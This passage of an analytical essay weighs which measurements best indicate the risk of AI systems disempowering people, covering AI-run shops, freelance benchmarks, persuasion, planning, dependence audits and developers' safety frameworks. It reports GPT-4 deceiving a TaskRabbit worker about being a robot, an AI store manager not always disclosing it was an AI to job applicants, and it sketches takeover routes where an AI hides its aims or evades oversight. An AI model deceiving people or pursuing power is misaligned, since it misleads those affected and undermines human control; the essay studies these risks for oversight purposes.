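Some accounts of these experiments make the AI sound more independent than it was. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as a business with no human input, but Anthropic's own report describes a good deal of it. The AI could not pay suppliers directly, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything. People also delivered the goods, filled the shelves and got it out of awkward deals. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August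 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines and says that the company would order goods and restock for the AI agents for a fee. Under this arrangement an AI paid for physical work, but the seller was its own sponsor.

By January 2026, Anthropic's vending machines rarely had an unprofitable week, but people were doing much of the work that prevented problems. This may explain why Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence that month, still listed running a vending machine profitably as something Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do.

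### Selling work online

An AI could also earn money by doing other people's work, which requires no shop or stock. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on jobs from the freelance market. The collection contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's result with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well, as explained in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

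When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The best rate had grown about sixfold, but the newer models also had better supporting software, and it's hard to say how much that contributed.

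OpenAI's GDPval, published a month before the index, had very different results. Professionals compared AI work with an expert's without knowing which was which, and judged the best model's work as good or better on just under half of the tasks. Most GDPval tasks involve producing reports, spreadsheets and slides, which language models do well, and OpenAI supplied the files needed to make them. Many of the index's freelance projects take longer and end in a building plan, a game or an animation, where one missing piece can make the whole delivery useless.

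On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another test of professional tasks with verifiable results, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the 122 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. None of these figures measures how large a share of a profession AI could take over. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third test, and concluded that even high scores wouldn't imply the automation of whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree a price and work out what a vague request means.

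A success rate of 16% would ruin a human freelancer, since five out of six clients would get inferior work. An AI with the same rate could still earn money if it could tell in advance which jobs it would do well and bid only for those. At the average price, the 38 projects that Fable 5 completed would have brought in about $23,000, and copies of the system could look for similar jobs all day. If the AI couldn't tell which jobs to take, bad reviews would soon put it out of business. The automation rate doesn't measure this ability.

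### An AI with human employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card.

Luna then hired strangers to do physical work. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also advertised for staff and interviewed applicants, though it didn't always tell them it was an AI. It hired two people. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) puts their pay at $22 to $24 an hour.

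People completed these jobs for an AI, with no robot involved, but they did not have to trust the AI to pay them. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff, guarantees their wages, and helped Luna with the lease and permits. An AI with no company behind it would have to find people willing to work for an employer they could not sue, and would probably have to pay them more, or in advance.

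Luna forgot to schedule anybody for opening day and had to call someone in at the last minute. Later scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days. It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna failed to apply the attendance policy it had written months earlier. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

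The staff make up for many of these failings. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). When Luna asks him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request to watch the shop floor. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Still, he calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

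The clerk's judgement makes Luna's job easier, because Luna doesn't have to understand everything it sees. But the same judgement would be inconvenient for a misaligned AI, since a clerk who leaves the electrical cover alone because removing it makes no sense might also refuse to disconnect a fire alarm.

Luna's shop has lost money. A reporter for the local news site SFGATE, quoted by Slashdot, said that by September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent takes roughly $250 and one eight-hour shift about $180, which leaves about $70 for everything else. If Luna meant $500 in sales, the estimate was too low, because the shop also has to buy its stock. A new boutique in an expensive district might lose money under a human manager too, and Andon Labs did not expect this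 one to make much money.

A post attributed to Luna, in *On Running a Real Business*, says that Luna approves orders and schedule changes without asking anyone, and that if the shop failed, the failure would be Luna's own. The SFGATE reporter wrote that people still have to rubber-stamp its decisions. Both accounts may well be true if Luna orders candles freely while people handle dismissals. But the failure would not be Luna's in the sense that matters most here, because Andon Labs holds the lease and bears the losses.

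Some of the other publicity provides little evidence. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm that an agent called Mona had been running for two weeks. An AI manager attracts curious customers, so the café's early sales are weak evidence of whether it can make a profit. In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, software for letting other people hand whole companies to AI agents with access to email, phones and banking. Pion may provide better evidence, because outside owners would have their own money at stake and would soon notice if the agents kept losing it.

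### Errands for AI agents

Websites have also begun to let AI agents hire people. The best known, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026. Sign-ups show that people are willing to do paid errands for an AI, but not that an AI has chosen an errand for its own purposes, paid for it and received what it needed. A start-up might, for example, tell its agent to hire somebody to hold up a sign as a publicity stunt. Counting a completed errand as economic agency would require a record of who chose the goal, who supplied the money and whether the AI checked the result.

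An AI doesn't need a special marketplace to hire people. Luna's painters came from Yelp. In 2023 OpenAI described a test in which GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers helped it use the site. The worker solved the puzzle, but that took seconds and required only ordinary sight.

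### Whether instructions can replace skill

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which workers build factories on an AI's instructions, which would be a much more ambitious use of hired labour. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called such a worker a "moist robot". He suggested that superintelligent AI could pay millions of people to work like this, even if they knew nothing about construction, because it would correct them whenever they put a part in the wrong place.

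If this worked, the supply of suitable workers would be enormous, because almost any healthy adult could do almost any job. The best experimental evidence on whether it works comes from biology. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks, some with language models and the internet, and the others with the internet only. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6%). The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but it was too small to rule out a useful effect.

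The estimate for individual tasks was more favourable, with people who had a language model about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but its uncertainty range includes no effect. A gain that large is also hard to reconcile with the main result. If it had applied separately to each of, say, three necessary steps, it would have multiplied the completion rate by 1.4³, or about 2.7, raising it from 6.6% to 18%. About 14 people would then have finished, but only four did. Either the true gain was smaller, or it came on steps that were not what stopped people from finishing.

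The trial tested models from mid-2025, and people had to know what to ask. Kokotajlo's AI would be far more capable and would point out mistakes without being asked. That could help a great deal with tasks where the hard part is knowing what to do next, such as assembling a shelf or finding the right valve. It would help less with manual skills that take practice. Learner drivers, for example, need dozens of hours behind the wheel even though their instructor can see exactly what they are doing wrong.

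A trial on repair work would test his idea more directly. Researchers could give novices a broken pump and one of four kinds of help: a repair manual, a chatbot, an AI watching through a camera, or an experienced mechanic on a video call. If the mechanic helped much more than the AI, better AI could close the gap. If even the mechanic helped little, the limit would be the novices' skill with their hands, which better advice wouldn't fix.

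But an AI with money could hire people who already have the skill. Luna phoned painters instead of teaching a shop assistant to paint walls. Coaching novices matters mainly when there are too few skilled workers, as there would be in the huge expansion Kokotajlo imagines, or when skilled workers would recognise a dangerous job and refuse it. Trained chemists, for example, would be more likely than novices to work out what they were making.

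### How much labour an AI could buy

An AI that had to pay workers from its own earnings could not yet hire much labour. Opus 5's record profit in the vending simulation is about $10,700 in a year. At Luna's wages, that would pay one clerk for less than 12 weeks. A thousand copies, each with its own machine and the same profit, could employ about 230 people full time if someone else paid for the computing. Real profits would probably be lower because the copies would compete with each other for customers.

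However, the tens of millions of people on whom AI systems depend already have employers who pay them. To direct their work, an AI would need authority over those employers' budgets and schedules, and a sponsor that was slow to take that authority back. Andon Labs gave Luna this kind of authority on a small scale.

AI agents have earned modest sums and hired a handful of people to do physical work, while a company signed the contracts, guaranteed the wages and corrected the mistakes. That is direct evidence against premise 2, but it is far from independent economic power, because no agent in these experiments had to keep its money or staff against its sponsor's wishes, and Andon Labs could close Luna's shop by cancelling one credit card.

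## Which measurements tell most about the risk

AI systems can now out-argue champion debaters in a text chat, but an AI agent with a shop and $100,000 failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day. Whether these results are alarming or reassuring depends on which is the better indicator of the risk of disempowerment.

A useful measurement would meet four criteria. It would test an ability that most non-physical routes to disempowerment require. That ability would be the one holding AI systems back, because measuring abilities they already have adds little information about the risk. The test would be valid, meaning that it measures what people use it to judge. A driving theory exam, for example, is not a valid test of whether someone can park. Finally, the test would give a warning while people could still act on it.

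| Ability | Do most non-physical routes need it? | Is it the scarce one? | Are current tests valid? | Would they warn early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes, because people must keep cooperating | Probably not, since AI already does well in short chats | Partly, because they use strangers and small stakes | Partly, but AI has already passed the level they test best |
| Strategic planning | Yes for a deliberate takeover, less so for a gradual one | Probably | Weakly, because most tasks have no opponent and take days at most | Only if they included opponents and setbacks |
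| Economic agency | Only where nobody else pays | Yes for an AI on its own, less so inside a company | Fairly, because some use real money, though sponsors help | Probably, because contracts and payrolls leave records |
| Robotics | No | Yes, but for physical work | Fairly, for physical work | No for loss of control, yes for self-sufficiency |

None of the four measurements does well on every criterion. Researchers have tested persuasion on far more people than anything else in the table, but it is also the ability AI systems seem closest to having. The tests for planning are the weakest, though a shortfall in that ability may matter most.

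### How the abilities combine

Suppose an AI is attempting one particular plan. It has a 0.8 chance of being persuasive enough, a 0.3 chance of planning well enough and a 0.6 chance of handling money well enough. These numbers are invented, and each chance is independent of the others. If the AI needs all three abilities, its chance of having what it needs is

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144.

If the AI needs all three abilities, doubling its planning score from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles its chance of success, while raising its persuasion score from 0.8 to a perfect 1 increases that chance by only 25%. If any one ability is enough, the AI fails only when all three fall short, so its chance of success is 1 − (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4), or 0.944. Most of that comes from persuasion, and doubling the planning score raises it only to 0.968.

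| Change | AI needs all three | Any one is enough | AI needs planning, plus persuasion or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.144 | 0.944 | 0.276 |
| Planning doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.288 | 0.968 | 0.552 |
| Economic agency rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.972 | 0.288 |
| Persuasion rises from 0.8 to 1 | 0.180 | 1.000 | 0.300 |

The last column is probably closest to reality for a deliberate takeover, because persuasion and money can partly replace each other. An AI can pay a builder or persuade him to help, but either way it has to work out which builder it needs.

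The abilities are unlikely to be independent, because one model would have all of them. If every AI that planned well enough also persuaded and earned money well enough, the chance of having all three abilities would be 0.3 instead of 0.144, and only better planning could raise that chance.

Nobody can yet replace the invented numbers with real ones, because shifts in opinion, time horizons and bank balances have no common scale, and none of them measures the probability that an AI will gain power.

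### Planning, persuasion or money

The argument for measuring planning is that money and persuasion achieve little if the AI uses them on the wrong people. Present systems also seem weakest at planning, particularly when a task needs judgement or an opponent fights back.

However, an AI might gain control without much planning. If an AI adviser leaned slightly towards building more data centres in every answer, and nobody corrected it, the bias could add up to a large gain in AI influence over ten years. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require an AI that wants power. Measurements of planning ability are therefore most useful for judging the risk of a takeover that people resist, and much less useful for one in which they hand over decisions willingly.

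Persuasion matters most once people have noticed a problem, because an AI without physical force would then have to persuade those who could switch it off not to. The authorities could freeze its money, and even a clever plan would be useless if people stopped following its advice. A persuasive AI could also get human strategists to make up for its own poor planning, though it would have to hide its real aim from people whose job is to work out what others want.

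We would therefore learn little from another two-point gain in conversations with strangers, and much more from the exercise in which officials are given a slanted adviser and later warned about it.

Economic agency is harder to fake than either. To run a profitable business, an AI has to plan ahead, bargain with suppliers, manage staff and deal with people who try to cheat it, and the accounts show whether it succeeded. If AI agents had run a hundred ordinary businesses at a profit for five years without humans rescuing them, that would be good evidence of all three abilities together. Poor results are much less informative, because an AI that could not keep a shop open might still influence how a ministry spends billions. The ministry already has the money, staff and legal right to sign contracts.

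The most useful ability test for judging the risk of a deliberate takeover would probably measure how well an AI can plan against people who are trying to stop it. But no ability test can show whether anyone has put the AI in a position to use that skill.

### Authority and dependence

A mediocre AI that decides every loan application in a country has more influence than a brilliant one that nobody consults. The same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another, so we need to measure who uses it and for what, as well as what it can do.

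The largest attempt so far, mainly from Anthropic, is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used privacy-protecting software to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

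They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above nature when she does not believe that. Or she might understand and value the forest, but submit an AI-written comment that misstates her position because she is short of time.

Since a transcript rarely shows what someone does afterwards, the study mostly measured the potential for such harm. The most common severe form, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Low rates can still affect many people. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, and one in 2,000 conversations was severe (an invented rate), there would be 400,000 severe cases a week.

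In some cases Sharma and colleagues found evidence of actual harm. Some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others asked the AI for permission to make everyday decisions. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know why. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

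Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A government could not rely on its officials' satisfaction with an AI adviser to warn it that they were losing independence, because satisfaction might rise instead. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes simply want to defer to the AI.

The study is much less informative about power over society. It covered consumers, and the problems were concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health, not public policy. Its definition also concerns what happens to a person in a conversation, not what she can still do without the AI. Losing a skill does not count unless the person needs it to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. For example, Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of the ability to navigate by the stars among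 people who have GPS.

A minister who agreed with her AI adviser's accurate advice might therefore score zero, even if she had dismissed all her economists and could not govern without the AI. The score would not reflect this dependence, which is what matters for a takeover. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured. They see a possible link between the two, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected human values.

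Measuring how much institutions delegate to AI would address the minister's problem more directly. Suppose a ministry makes 1,000 decisions a year and an AI recommends an answer to 900 of them. We could learn little from that number alone, because officials might check every recommendation carefully. It would help to know how many decisions officials worked out before seeing the AI's answer. A low rate of disagreement is also ambiguous, since the AI may be right or the officials may have stopped evaluating its recommendations.

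Auditors could tell those explanations apart by planting errors. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Similarly, an auditor could add wrong recommendations to an official's queue, then correct them before they took effect. If officials caught 80% of the errors in one year and 30% three years later, they would be losing the ability to overrule the AI, even if its real advice had improved.

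The decisions would also need to be weighted by importance, because an AI's decisions on 500 parking permits matter less than a decision about who audits it.

The remaining question is how easily an institution could withdraw a system it already uses. Stopping the program is the simple part. OpenAI says its *Control Room* system can halt a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company has also paused training, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra until they meet its safety standards. But delaying a model that customers do not yet have is much easier than removing one that runs a country's benefit payments.

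A ministry could measure its dependence on AI by switching its AI off for a week each year and recording which services stopped, how much work piled up and how long staff took to catch up. If clearing the backlog took two days in the first year and six weeks in the fourth, the ministry would be growing more dependent, even if nobody yet had a reason to distrust the system. Repeating the test without notice would be useful, because managers who knew the date could hire temporary staff. The result would hold even if a hostile AI behaved perfectly throughout, because the test measures how well the ministry copes without it.

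These measurements meet the last criterion better than most tests of ability, because people delegate decisions before they lose the power to take them back. However, the measurements cannot show whether the AI is misaligned. A ministry that depends on a trustworthy AI adviser is in a fragile position, but it has not lost control to a hostile AI.

### What developers and regulators track

AI companies publish rules that name the abilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards each one calls for. They disagree about persuasion.

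OpenAI used to track persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. The highest level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would handle it through its guidelines for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

OpenAI left persuasion out of its *Preparedness Framework* because the framework covers only severe harm and persuasion did not fit the criteria. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. By that definition, a country could lose control of its future to an AI adviser without suffering severe harm, if everyone stayed healthy and the economy grew.

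In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI. He argued that the company was considering only mundane and reversible harms. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as a matter for society and regulators.

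Google did the opposite in September of that year, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches it when it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. It recommends weaker protection against theft for these models than for models that could automate AI research, because it believes manipulation would cause harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

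That reasoning suits a burst of election propaganda better than a slow loss of control. Slow harm gives people time to respond only if they notice it, and a persuasive AI might weaken the defences Google relies on, which could include the press, expert advice and public debate. Google also classes manipulation as misuse, so its threshold covers people exploiting a model, not a model manipulating people for its own ends.

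Google has a separate level for misaligned models that covers stealth and situational awareness. It applies when a model understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. These abilities are closer to strategic planning. In 2025, OpenAI made "long-range autonomy" a research category, which meant it would study the ability but not yet track it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that only hacking ability triggered the company's safeguards against misalignment. A model that was an excellent political strategist but a poor hacker would presumably not have triggered them.

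OpenAI promised to revise the framework after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The changes it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concerned monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion, and it had apparently not published a revised framework by mid-November. According to the OECD incident summary *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), the company also dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups.

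OpenAI revised its guidelines for model behaviour in October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that human agency is now one of the guidelines' five core values, and that models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully meet the new guidelines.

Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concentrates on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important, and the company leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on social effects. But the policy does include a threshold based partly on use, for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a system make a strong argument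 that it will not commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained, and later in governments. The threshold fits the case of the minister's adviser much better than a persuasion test score would, because it includes reliance and access as part of the danger. However, Anthropic does not specify how much reliance counts as heavy, and a ministry could become dependent long before its supplier noticed.

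The policy also commits the company to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now says it cannot follow its recommendations for the whole industry alone, because less careful competitors might overtake it.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks, so companies cannot choose to leave them out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it and assess it again.

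The rules have already changed what companies write down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, covers both harmful manipulation and loss of control. It thus includes a risk that OpenAI removed from another document. The Code's main weakness is that developers estimate their own models' risks and judge whether those risks are acceptable. A developer could also meet the requirement with tests on paid volunteers, which would reveal little about a minister who has relied on the same adviser for five years.

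### What robotics measurements are still good for

Robotics measurements are a poor guide to whether people are losing control, but they help us estimate how long AI will depend on people, and so how long people would have to reverse a takeover.

Shipments of humanoid robots are a poor guide to the risk, because most go to entertainment, data collection or research. It would be more useful to count the people that AI production still needs, as Cotra proposes, and to measure how many of their jobs robots can do in an ordinary workplace and whether robots can repair one another. The results would be most informative alongside the yearly switch-off exercise. A country that needed two years to learn to manage without its AI would have time to recover even if it discovered a problem late, provided robots were still 20 years from replacing the repair crews. If they were only a year away, it would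 have to start before it was sure that anything was wrong.

The speed of robotics research is also worth measuring. Anthropic includes robotics among the fields in which automated research could upset the international balance of power, although for now it tests only whether AI can automate AI research. If the time between working prototypes fell from months to weeks, forecasts based on the old pace would be out of date well before the new robots appeared in sales figures.
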